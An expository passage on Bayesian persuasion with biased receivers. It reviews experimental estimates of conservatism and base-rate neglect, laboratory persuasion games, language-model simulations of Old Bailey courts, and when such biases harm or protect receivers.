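A sender can act on much weaker evidence that a receiver is biased when the bias multiplies the sender's payoff. In the earlier example of a rare disease, the clinic can persuade 10 percent of unbiased patients to accept treatment, or 40 percent of patients who overweight small probabilities. Designing the test for the biased patients persuades more people overall if they make up more than a quarter of all patients, even though the others will then refuse.

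## How biased receivers are in experiments

To exploit a bias, a sender has to know which way receivers err and by how much. Psychologists began measuring such errors in the 1960s, with problems that give people all the information they need to apply Bayes' rule. In an example that Ward Edwards published in 1968, one urn holds 70 percent red poker chips and 30 percent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. Most people say there is a 70 or 80 percent chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn, but the correct answer is 97 percent.

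### The exponents in Grether's rule

Grether's rule puts an exponent α on the prior and an exponent β on the evidence. If the two urns are equally likely at the start, α has no effect, so people's errors reflect only β. In pooled results from 16 papers with comparable problems, β is 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. People respond to evidence in the right direction but far too weakly. The error is much smaller when they see a single chip; β then averages 0.70, or 0.86 with payment.

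In problems with unequal priors, the estimate of α is 0.60, or 0.43 with payment, so people also give the prior too little weight. Though they can sound like opposite errors, the same person can show both conservatism (β below 1) and base-rate neglect (α below 1), because the two exponents can vary independently. When people see signals one after another and report a belief each time, estimates from eight papers average 0.53 for β (ranging from 0.25 to 1.23) and 0.88 for α (ranging from 0.51 to 1.88).

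The table applies these figures to the prosecutor, who needs the receiver's belief in guilt to reach 0.5, and to the defence lawyer, who needs the receiver's belief in innocence to reach 0.9. The pairings are rough, because the estimates of α in the middle three rows come from samples of all sizes.

| Source of the estimates | β | α | Prosecutor's best conviction rate | Lawyer's best release rate |
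|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 60% | 77.8% |
| One signal, with payment | 0.86 | 0.43 | 75.8% | 73.6% |
| One signal, all experiments | 0.70 | 0.60 | 63.9% | 72.7% |
| Several signals at once, with payment | 0.38 | 0.43 | 56.8% | 70.2% |
| Signals one after another | 0.53 | 0.88 | 47.1% | 71.9% |

The prosecutor gains when α is smaller than β and loses when α is larger. The experiments include both cases. The single-signal rows are probably the best guide to the court example, because the prosecutor's original message g favours guilt by 7 to 3, the same ratio by which one red chip favours Edwards's mostly red urn. The lawyer loses in every row, because underweighting the prior and underweighting the evidence both lower the judge's belief in innocence.

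A sender who relies on averages can also misjudge individuals. In several experiments, between a third and a half of participants did not change their belief after a new signal. Suppose that 40 percent of judges ignore evidence and the rest follow Bayes' rule. On average, their beliefs move 60 percent of the way to the correct posterior, the same as those of a single conservative judge. A prosecutor who designs a scheme for that conservative judge expects to win 47 percent of cases but wins only 28 percent before the mixed group. The standard scheme would win 36 percent before that group. Coutts (2017) attributed the whole shortfall in updating to people who do not update, but other researchers found that those who do still update too little.

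### When the same evidence has different effects

People pay more attention to the proportion of signals on each side than to their number. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in 1972 with two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked a and the other with one-third. They told different groups that a sample contained four a's and two b's, eight and four, or 40 and 20. The correct probabilities that the sample came from the first deck are 80 percent, 94 percent and 99.9999 percent. The median answers were 68, 70 and 70 percent.

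This is a problem for two results described earlier. Two a's out of two and 51 out of 100 are equally strong evidence, but people find the first more convincing. Their belief is therefore not a fixed function of the correct posterior, so de Clippel and Zhang's method does not strictly apply to them. Levy and colleagues' most powerful schemes rely on a slight majority among hundreds of weak reports, which would hardly move a receiver who judges by the proportion of reports on each side.

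The bias also depends on the strength of each signal. Griffin and Tversky (1992) found that people underinfer when a signal is much more common in one state than in the other, but overinfer when the two rates are close. After the strongest sample, the median belief was 0.90 instead of 0.999 with rates of 60 and 25 percent, and 0.85 instead of 0.80 with rates of 60 and 50 percent. A sender can therefore change β by changing the scheme.

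The measured exponents also make Kobayashi's empty messages look less powerful. With β at 0.53 and α at 0.88, the prosecutor needs four empty reports before the real one just to get back to the 60 percent that a Bayesian judge allows. Even this result assumes that people treat each new belief as the prior for the next message. Kraemer and Weber (2004) and Shu and Wu (2003) found that final beliefs depended on how the experimenter grouped the same signals, which fits the assumption. But the effect in Kraemer and Weber's experiment was marginal, and Sarnoff's more recent results suggest that people judge successive signals as a group.

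### Persuasion games in the laboratory

Urn problems have no sender with something to gain. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) adds one by turning the court example into a game for 384 undergraduates at New York University. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The sender first announces a scheme, which produces the message with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the session. Otherwise the sender sees the ball and can secretly revise the scheme. Senders can lie about the colour in half the sessions and can only withhold it in the rest.

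A sender who can fully commit and is free to lie does best by reporting "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would have made. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless to such a receiver, and 1 means full disclosure. Students played 25 rounds, changing partners after each one, and the figures come from the last ten.

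| Sessions | Commitment 20% | Commitment 80% | Commitment 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders may lie, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders may lie, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Senders may only withhold, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders may only withhold, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who could only withhold less informative, as the theory predicts, but the changes were smaller than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to senders. With 80 percent commitment, about three in ten strategies in each kind of session were what a sender with no commitment would choose, and so gave up the advantage that commitment offered. In these strategies, senders who could lie reported "red" whatever the colour, and senders who could only withhold revealed nearly everything.

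Receivers understood commitment better. In the sessions with lying and full commitment, they were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red after the message "red" if the announced scheme would raise a Bayesian's belief in red above 0.5 than if it would not. With only 20 percent commitment, the difference was 6 points. They were right to give the announcement less weight in that case, because the sender could usually overturn it.

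Receivers were much less reliable at using a scheme that the sender had to follow. In a version with full commitment, 70 students and only two messages, receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the correct posterior was above 0.5, and 11 percent of the time when it was below. The name of the message also influenced them, although a Bayesian would have ignored it. At posteriors of 0.5 or more, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" but 38 percent if it was "blue".

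This behaviour was mostly consistent within each person. Almost nine in ten receivers had a personal cut-off that explained more than 80 percent of their guesses. About a quarter had a cut-off within five percentage points of a Bayesian's, while others were noticeably harder or easier to convince. A sender in this game therefore doesn't know how hard a particular receiver will be to convince.

Fréchette and colleagues estimated how a typical receiver responds and then calculated the sender's best reply. A partly revealing scheme still earned more than full disclosure, and full disclosure earned more than revealing nothing, which was the theory's main prediction. But the differences in payoff were smaller than with Bayesian receivers, and the best scheme revealed more, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. Under this scheme, the sender reports "red" for about 37 percent of blue balls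 instead of half, which raises the correct posterior after "red" to 0.57.

In another version, with 72 students, the experimenters reduced the receiver's reward for correctly guessing red, which raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. Senders responded with more informative schemes, and 40 percent of their choices were close to the new optimum. Students can evidently adjust to a receiver who is harder to persuade when they can see the reason in the payoffs, but an error in the receiver's updating would be harder for them to detect.

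### Two kinds of error

A receiver can misjudge the sender's strategy or make mistakes with the probabilities. In earlier cheap-talk experiments, many receivers believed senders too readily. In experiments on voluntary disclosure, many underestimated how likely it was that a sender who withheld information had something to hide. Jin, Luca and Martin, for example, found that receivers did this and that senders took advantage by withholding more.

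In *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, Guan uses one set of persuasion games to estimate receivers' errors in reasoning about the sender separately from their errors in updating. A receiver can learn something from the sender's disclosure policy and more from the signal it produces, so Guan asks for beliefs at different stages. The two kinds of error are similar in size, largely unrelated, and stable across the settings tested.

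This means that a sender who tests a receiver for one bias learns little about the other. For example, a merchant who underreacts to fraud warnings may or may not be naive about the marketplace's motives. The finding also supports the usual practice of modelling the biases separately, though a complete model would need both.

Errors in judging probability do not have a single source either. Researchers considered several explanations for people's answers to one set of base-rate problems. Together, these accounted for 30 to 45 percent of the variation in answers, and none accounted for more than about 24 percent alone. A sender who knows that base-rate neglect is common still cannot predict one person's answer with much confidence.

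### Noisy choices

The online workers in Tang and Ho's urn experiment knew exactly what each urn contained, so they had no sender's strategy to misread. The prior probability of the favoured urn was 0.4 for 199 workers and 0.2 for the other 201. The experimenters chose the urns' contents so that a Bayesian who saw a red ball would reach the same posteriors, from 0.2 to 0.9, in both groups.

Bayesian workers would have made the same choices in both groups at any given posterior, but these workers did not. Nor did they switch urns abruptly at 0.5. The share choosing the favoured urn rose gradually with the posterior, as it does in a discrete-choice model, where the receiver adds random noise to the value of each option and then picks the higher. At a posterior μ, such a receiver chooses the favoured urn with probability

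1 / (1 + e^(−b(2μ − 1))),

where b measures how sharply choices respond to payoffs. With b = 5, the probability is 50 percent at a posterior of 0.5, 73 percent at 0.6 and 88 percent at 0.7.

Tang and Ho fitted their full model, in which some workers also guess at random, to four-fifths of the data at a time and used it to predict the rest. Its squared error was 0.042 for the higher prior and 0.051 for the lower one, compared with 0.123 for both under a model of Bayesian workers mixed with random guessers. This is good evidence that the gradual curve describes these workers better than a step does.

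The experiment is weaker evidence about why the curve is gradual. Each person's responses could be partly random, but a group of people with different fixed cut-offs would produce a similar curve, and Fréchette and colleagues found many students with fixed cut-offs. The difference matters to a sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly. Pan and colleagues' search methods could find a fixed cut-off, but if responses were partly random, one refusal would be a poor guide to the next response.

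Fréchette and colleagues also fitted a model of noisy choice to both players, in which each allows for the other's mistakes. In theory, with full commitment, senders who may lie reveal as much as senders who may only withhold information, but the students' correlations differed by 0.43. The fitted model reproduced 70 to 80 percent of such gaps. However, the sender strategies it included were taken from the data separately for each kind of session, which probably built part of the gap into the model.

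### Simulated courts

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built persuasion games from transcripts of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model divided each trial into pieces of evidence, rated how strongly each pointed to guilt and noted which pieces overlapped. Other models then played the role of the court, seeing the evidence over three rounds and deciding whether to convict.

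The researchers told these models to follow a particular updating rule, such as Bayes' rule, Grether's rule or a pull towards a reference belief. The larger models mostly changed their behaviour in the expected direction. After a first round that began with the strongest evidence for the prosecution, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 56 percent of cases under Bayes' rule, in 7 percent when told to stay near a reference belief, and in 88 percent when told to overinfer. Small models followed the instructions poorly. Every model was also sensitive to the order of the evidence, even when told to follow Bayes' rule.

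Cheng and colleagues then trained three small models to match the formulas. The average error of one, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 0.237 to 0.175 on parameter values outside the training range. These errors measure the distance between a model's belief and the formula's answer, so they do not show which formula describes people best.

The human data are the real verdicts from 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. For each session, Cheng and colleagues estimated the α and β that best explained the verdicts and gave these estimates to the language models. With them, the stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 percent more often than when given only a description of the person to imitate. Measured exponents therefore seem to contain some useful information about real decisions.

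But Cheng and colleagues fitted only Grether's rule to the verdicts, so we can't tell whether it fits better than conservatism or motivated reasoning. The exponents are also hard to interpret. Juries decided these cases, so the exponents for a session may describe a mixture of people. And if a court weighs all the evidence at once with a threshold of 0.5, only the ratio of α to β matters, so many pairs of exponents would fit equally well.

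### Do schemes tuned to a bias work?

Two calculations suggest that a sender would gain by giving real receivers stronger evidence than is optimal in theory. Fréchette and colleagues calculated the best reply to their receivers after the sessions, and Tang and Ho based their advice to aim for a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7 on the same choices they used to fit their model. None of the experiments in this section tested a scheme designed for a bias measured in one group against the standard scheme on a new group.

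Cheng and colleagues trained small language models as senders against simulated receivers. Some senders faced only Bayesian receivers, while others faced a mixture of receivers with different updating rules. The senders trained on the mixture shifted receivers' beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than the others did, and they kept an advantage against GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training. The predicted gain therefore appeared, but it came from preparing for many kinds of receiver and might not carry over to people.

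Human senders sometimes adapt to a predictable receiver. In *Truth-Telling in a Sender–Receiver Game*, Zhang, Moisan and colleagues (2022) recruited online participants for a repeated game and analysed 95 pairs. The receiver chooses between a safe option, which gives the sender 30 points and the receiver 20, and a risky option, which gives the receiver 4 or 36 with equal probability and the sender at most 20. Only the sender knows what the risky option will yield. The sender always gets more from the safe option, so they have a reason to lie when the risky one would give the receiver 36.

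Senders lied more when lying paid more, but they did not change their behaviour after receivers caught them. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human receivers with algorithms that responded consistently. Senders then learned to mislead by telling the truth when they expected the algorithm to do the opposite of what they said. This shows that people can exploit a regular pattern of response once they recognise it, though the receivers here were not people.

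The best evidence that senders can gain against human receivers is still Ettinger and Jehiel's Paris experiment, in which senders who built up trust before lying earned more than those who lied earlier. The senders found this tactic themselves, and it exploited a mistake about strategy. None of the experiments described here shows a comparable gain from schemes designed to exploit conservatism or base-rate neglect.

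### Small stakes and student samples

Most of these receivers had little reason to be careful. Tang and Ho paid three cents for a correct guess, so a worker with a posterior of 0.6 who picked the less likely urn lost an average of 0.6 cents. The same mistake in Fréchette and colleagues' game cost 40 cents. In a discrete-choice model, higher stakes make choices less random, which moves the sender's best scheme towards the one that is best against a Bayesian. But that scheme leaves a Bayesian indifferent after the persuasive message, so either choice then gives the same expected payoff, however high the stakes are.

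Paying people for accuracy does not clearly correct their errors in judging probabilities either. The experiments that paid have a higher β, which is closer to Bayes' rule, but a lower α, which is further from it. They also differ from the unpaid experiments in other ways, so payment may not be the cause. People also tend to report probabilities that are too close to an even split among the options on offer, so some of the measured error may be only in the reported number and not affect what they do.

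The samples are also narrow. Fréchette and colleagues' students came from one university, and more than 90 percent of Tang and Ho's workers reported at least a college education. Professional judges, investors or doctors might do better. Strub (1969) found that students with 114 hours of lectures and practice in probability came much closer to Bayes' rule than beginners did.

Experience without such teaching seems to help less. Martin and Gettys (1969) told some participants the true state after each problem and detected no improvement over 200 trials, except possibly at the start. Donnell and DuCharme (1975) gave people the correct probability after each of 60 problems, which removed their underinference, mostly within the first ten. The same people then overinferred on a new kind of problem that beginners usually get right. A sender who assumes that an experienced receiver is still conservative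 could therefore be wrong about the direction of the receiver's error as well as its size.

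## When the mismatch harms the receiver

A sender can gain from a receiver's error, but the error doesn't always harm the receiver, and some errors even leave the receiver better off. To tell which errors do harm, we have to judge the receiver's results by the true probabilities, because receivers with mistaken beliefs are also mistaken about how well they are doing.

### Counting wrong verdicts

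In the court example, suppose that 30 percent of defendants are actually guilty, and that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both count as errors. A judge with no information acquits everyone and is wrong 30 percent of the time.

If the judge's prior is 0.4, the prosecutor can send g for two-thirds of innocent defendants and still get a conviction each time. Of a hundred defendants, 70 are innocent, and the judge convicts 46.7 of them. The judge also convicts all 30 guilty defendants, so the error rate is 46.7 percent. The other rows are calculated the same way from the conviction rates given earlier for the mismatched priors of Alonso and Câmara and the updating errors of de Clippel and Zhang.

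| Judge | True probability of guilt after g | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Any of these judges, with no information | – | 30% |
| Correct Bayesian | 0.50 | 30% |
| Prior of 0.4 | 0.39 | 46.7% |
| Prior of 0.2 | 0.63 | 17.5% |
| Conservative, weight 0.8 on the correct posterior | 0.55 | 24.5% |
| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 45.8% |
| Inferring too little, β = 0.5 | 0.70 | 12.9% |
| Inferring too much, β = 2 | 0.40 | 45.8% |

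After g, each of these judges believes the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5. If the true probability is lower, most of their convictions are mistakes.

The prosecutor always sends g for the guilty, so every wrong verdict is the conviction of an innocent person, and the error rate is the conviction rate minus 30 percentage points. Each extra conviction the prosecutor gains from the judge's mistaken beliefs is therefore another wrong verdict. Judges who are too easy to convince make more errors than they would with no information, while judges who are too hard to convince make fewer than a correct Bayesian would.

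The conservative judge does better only because the prosecutor knows about the conservatism and provides stronger evidence to overcome it. The sceptical judges don't use evidence any better. If the prosecutor kept to the standard investigation, the conservative judge would put the probability of guilt after g at 0.46, acquit everyone and be wrong 30 percent of the time.

A judge who is being harmed cannot tell from their own beliefs. The judge with a prior of 0.4 expects to be wrong 40 percent of the time with or without the investigation, and so sees no reason to refuse it.

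### Why it is safe to react too little

Pan and colleagues prove that, whatever the sender's scheme, conservative receivers who start from the correct prior never do worse on average than they would with no information. A short argument shows that this also holds after each message.

Let a₀ be the receiver's best action at the prior μ₀. Write G(a, b) for the expected gain from taking action a instead of a₀ when the states have probabilities b. After a message with correct posterior μ, the receiver believes b = (1 − w)μ₀ + wμ, where w is above 0 and at most 1. An expected gain is an average over states, so

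G(a, b) = (1 − w) G(a, μ₀) + w G(a, μ).

If the receiver chooses a, then G(a, b) is at least zero, because a looks at least as good as a₀ under the receiver's belief. G(a, μ₀) is at most zero, because a₀ is best under the prior. The equation can hold only if G(a, μ) is at least zero, so the chosen action is at least as good as the default under the correct probabilities too.

Evidence strong enough to move a conservative receiver is more than strong enough to justify the move, so at worst the receiver misses an opportunity. This holds even if the weight w varies from one message to the next. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* credits the full account of which updating rules have this protection to Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (1997) and to Luca Braghieri (2023).

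The argument fails at the equation if the judge's prior is wrong. After g, the judge with a prior of 0.4 believes 0.5, while the correct posterior is 0.39. No weight w satisfies the equation, because 0.5 does not lie between the true prior, 0.3, and the correct posterior. Pan and colleagues' own proof also fails, because it requires the receiver's beliefs to average to the true prior, and this judge's beliefs average 0.383.

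A wrong prior can also happen to be safe. The judge with a prior of 0.2 has a posterior of 0.5 after g, when the correct one is 0.63, so the equation still holds, as it does for a conservative judge. With two states and two actions, a receiver is safe whenever the default action is right for the true prior and the error in their own prior makes them more reluctant to abandon that action.

A person who overreacts has no such protection. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) study a malevolent player who knows how a person updates and chooses what to offer them. If the person's beliefs move further from the prior than Bayes' rule allows, this player can make the person's expected loss arbitrarily large. Suppose some evidence should move a person's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.4 but moves it to 0.5. If they are offered a bet that pays $1.20 if the defendant is guilty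 and costs $1 if not, they expect to gain 10 cents, but on the correct probabilities they lose 12 cents on average. This loss grows in proportion to the stakes. In the court example, the harm is limited only because the judge chooses between two verdicts and the prosecutor cannot add a third.

### Better information can still hurt

The guarantee for conservative receivers covers having some information rather than none, but not having more rather than less, and *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* gives a counterexample. An investor can gain 20 from a good project or lose 30 on a bad one, so they should invest if the probability of a good project is at least 0.6. The investor's prior is 0.5, and they move only halfway from it to the correct posterior.

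A simple report leads to a correct posterior of 0 a third of the time and 0.75 otherwise. After the favourable result, the investor believes 0.625 and invests, for an average payoff of 5. A more detailed report splits the favourable result into two equally likely ones, with correct posteriors of 0.625 and 0.875. The investor should invest after both, but the weaker one raises their belief only to 0.5625. They now invest only after the stronger one and their average payoff falls to 4.58, so an honest adviser would do better to give this investor the simple report.

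*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that, in general, more informative data can hurt the receiver if and only if the receiver's true expected loss is not concave as a function of the correct posterior. The conservative judge's loss is not concave because it rises to 0.55 at a posterior of 0.55, then drops suddenly to 0.45 as the judge starts to convict.

### Treating related facts as unrelated

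Some receivers are right about each fact separately but overlook how the facts are connected. In *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2025) describe a company that hires a sustainability consultant to advise on a new project. The company wants to go ahead only if the project is profitable, and the consultant wants it to go ahead only if the project is sustainable. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the decision is right by their own standard and 0 otherwise.

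The project is both sustainable and profitable with probability 0.15, sustainable but loss-making with probability 0.2, unsustainable but profitable with probability 0.15, and neither with probability 0.5. Without advice, the company drops the project, which is the right choice with probability 0.7.

If the company knows these figures, the consultant recommends every sustainable project, including the loss-making ones. To keep the recommendation credible, the consultant also recommends a third of the projects that are profitable but unsustainable. The company then thinks a recommended project has an even chance of being profitable, and goes ahead. The consultant gets 0.95 on average, and the company gets 0.7, the same as it would without advice.

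Now suppose the company knows that 35 percent of projects are sustainable and 30 percent are profitable, but treats the two as independent. It then puts the probability that a project is both at 0.105 instead of 0.15, because it overlooks that sustainable projects are more often profitable. It therefore finds the same recommendation less convincing, and the consultant has to recommend 72 percent of the profitable but unsustainable projects to persuade it. The company's average payoff rises to 0.758, and the consultant's falls to 0.892.

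The sum of the two payoffs is the same in both cases. When a project has both qualities or neither, the two sides agree and both get what they want. When it has only one, they disagree and exactly one side gets what it wants, so persuasion only determines which side that is.

Senkov and Kerman prove that ignoring the connection helps the receiver if it makes cases of agreement seem rarer than they are, and hurts the receiver if it makes them seem more common. In some cases the mistake makes no difference because the sender gets everything it wants anyway. For an example of harm, suppose the totals are still 35 and 30 percent, but only 5 percent of projects are both sustainable and profitable. A company that treats the two as independent then overestimates its common ground with the consultant. The consultant can recommend 43 percent of the sustainable loss-makers and none of the unsustainable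 profitable projects. As a result, the company is right only 62 percent of the time, less often than with no advice.

### A useful prejudice

De Clippel and Zhang give an example of a buyer who benefits from being biased, in the sense described earlier, against a brand. They offer it in response to Joel Sobel's 2013 suggestion that it might be interesting to look for biases that don't harm the receiver, since evolution would presumably not eliminate them.

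Suppose the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer can get 0.6 elsewhere. The seller does best to reveal only whether the value is above some cut-off. A buyer who updates correctly will buy if the average value above the cut-off is 0.6, so the seller sets the cut-off at 0.2. The buyer then buys 80 percent of the time and gains nothing on average, because the purchases worth less than 0.6 cancel out those worth more.

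Now suppose the buyer gives a weight of 0.25 to the opinion that the product is worthless. The buyer will then buy only if the average value is at least 0.8, so the seller has to raise the cut-off to 0.6, the value at which a fully informed buyer would start buying. The buyer's average payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.68, the highest possible.

A stronger prejudice is less useful. With a weight of 0.35, the buyer turns down many good products and gets a payoff of 0.65. Above 0.4, no evidence can persuade the buyer to buy, and the payoff returns to 0.6. A bias in the product's favour harms the buyer at any strength. If the buyer gives a weight of 0.2 to the opinion that the product is perfect, the seller can sell every time with an uninformative advertisement, and the buyer's payoff falls to 0.5.

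### When the sender does not know the bias

A sender's ignorance of a receiver's bias can help or harm the receiver, as Pan and colleagues show with a pair of examples. Their numbers would fit a founder pitching a start-up to an investor. The start-up succeeds with probability 0.1. The investor can stay out, take a small stake that gains 4 or loses 1, or take a large stake that gains 54 or loses 51. A small stake is worth taking if the probability of success is at least 0.2, and a large one if it is at least 0.5. The founder gets 2 from a small stake and 10 from a large one.

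A founder who thinks the investor follows Bayes' rule aims for the large stake, with a pitch that raises the correct posterior to 0.5 one time in five. Suppose the investor is conservative and moves only a fifth of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. Their belief then reaches only 0.18, so they stay out and earn nothing. A founder who knew this would aim for the small stake instead, which requires a correct posterior of 0.6. The investor would then earn 1/3 on average, so this investor is better off if the founder knows they are conservative.

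If the investor moves a third of the way instead, the mistaken pitch brings them to 0.23. They take the small stake and earn 0.3 on average. An informed founder would see that a correct posterior of 0.4 is enough for a small stake and supply weaker evidence, so the investor would earn only 0.25. The mistaken founder provides more evidence here than the small stake requires, whereas in the first case they provide too little to have any effect.

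The pattern is simpler in the court example because the judge has only two verdicts. A judge with base-rate neglect is easily convinced, and is wrong 45.8 percent of the time if the prosecutor knows about the bias but only 30 percent if the prosecutor assumes Bayes' rule, so this judge should hide the bias. A conservative judge is hard to convince and should make the bias known, because the error rate is 24.5 percent if the prosecutor knows about it and 30 percent if the prosecutor assumes Bayes' rule.

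Courts could also keep the prosecutor from knowing which judge will hear the case. Kosterina (2022) suggests this in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, which studies a prosecutor who does not know the judge's prior and plans for the worst one possible. Defendants in her model vary in how guilty they are. A more ignorant prosecutor seeks convictions across a wider range of defendants, which hurts the judge, but wins them less often against each kind of defendant, which helps. Either effect can be larger, so a little more ignorance can hurt both players. But the judge always prefers an ignorant prosecutor to a perfectly informed one, and does best when the prosecutor knows nothing about the prior. The prosecutor then has to provide evidence so strong that the judge convicts only those whom a fully informed judge would convict.

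With only two states, guilt and innocence, a prosecutor who plans for the worst case always prepares for the most sceptical judge, which protects all the others. A prosecutor who maximises the expected payoff may not. When the judge's prior is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, hiding it from the prosecutor leads them to choose the strict investigation that convinces both types of judge, and the average error rate falls from 32.1 to 17.5 percent. But if 70 percent of judges have the 0.4 prior, the prosecutor chooses the looser investigation. The sceptical judges then acquit everyone, and hiding the prior raises the average error rate from 37.9 to 41.7 percent.

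Ignorance of the receiver's bias can also help when the sender's data are not tailored to anyone. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* points out that averaging over many possible decision rules smooths out the jumps that make better information harmful. For example, suppose judges' cut-offs for conviction are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the correct posterior probability of guilt is p, their average error rate is 2p(1 − p). This function is concave, so more informative evidence never hurts the judges on average, although it can hurt almost any one of them.

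### What receivers can do about it

In these results, receivers benefit from asking for more evidence than they need. If the judge convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, the prosecutor would have to limit wrongful convictions to 3.3 percent of all cases. But a judge who minds both kinds of error equally will be tempted to convict at 0.6, and a prosecutor who expects this will supply no more evidence than is necessary. A fixed bias avoids this problem because the receiver can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. A binding legal standard of proof would have the same effect without requiring the judge to believe anything false.

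Being able to check the truth can also protect a receiver. Suppose the judge can find out the truth, but doing so is 0.2 times as bad for the judge as a wrong verdict. After a message that puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, checking is worthwhile. To keep the judge from checking, the prosecutor has to raise that probability to 0.8, which lowers the error rate to 7.5 percent even though the judge never checks. Matysková and Montes (2021) find that in such games generally, the sender designs the message so that the receiver doesn't seek more information, and the receiver's ability to do so hurts the sender. But they also find that the receiver can end up worse off than if checking had been impossible, so access to other sources doesn't always protect the receiver.

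Stubbornness does not always help the receiver, because scepticism improves the evidence only if the sender has been holding something back and is able to respond. A conservative judge with a threshold of 0.9 acquits even defendants whose guilt the prosecutor has proved, and a patient who discounts an honest doctor's advice loses a benefit the doctor was trying to provide.

Receivers also cannot protect themselves simply by biasing their judgments in one direction, because the same bias can help against one sender and hurt against another. Base-rate neglect raises the judge's error rate from 30 to 45.8 percent when the prosecutor runs the investigation. When the defence lawyer runs it and the judge requires a 0.9 probability of innocence for release, the same bias reduces releases of guilty defendants from 7.8 to 5.1 percent of all defendants.
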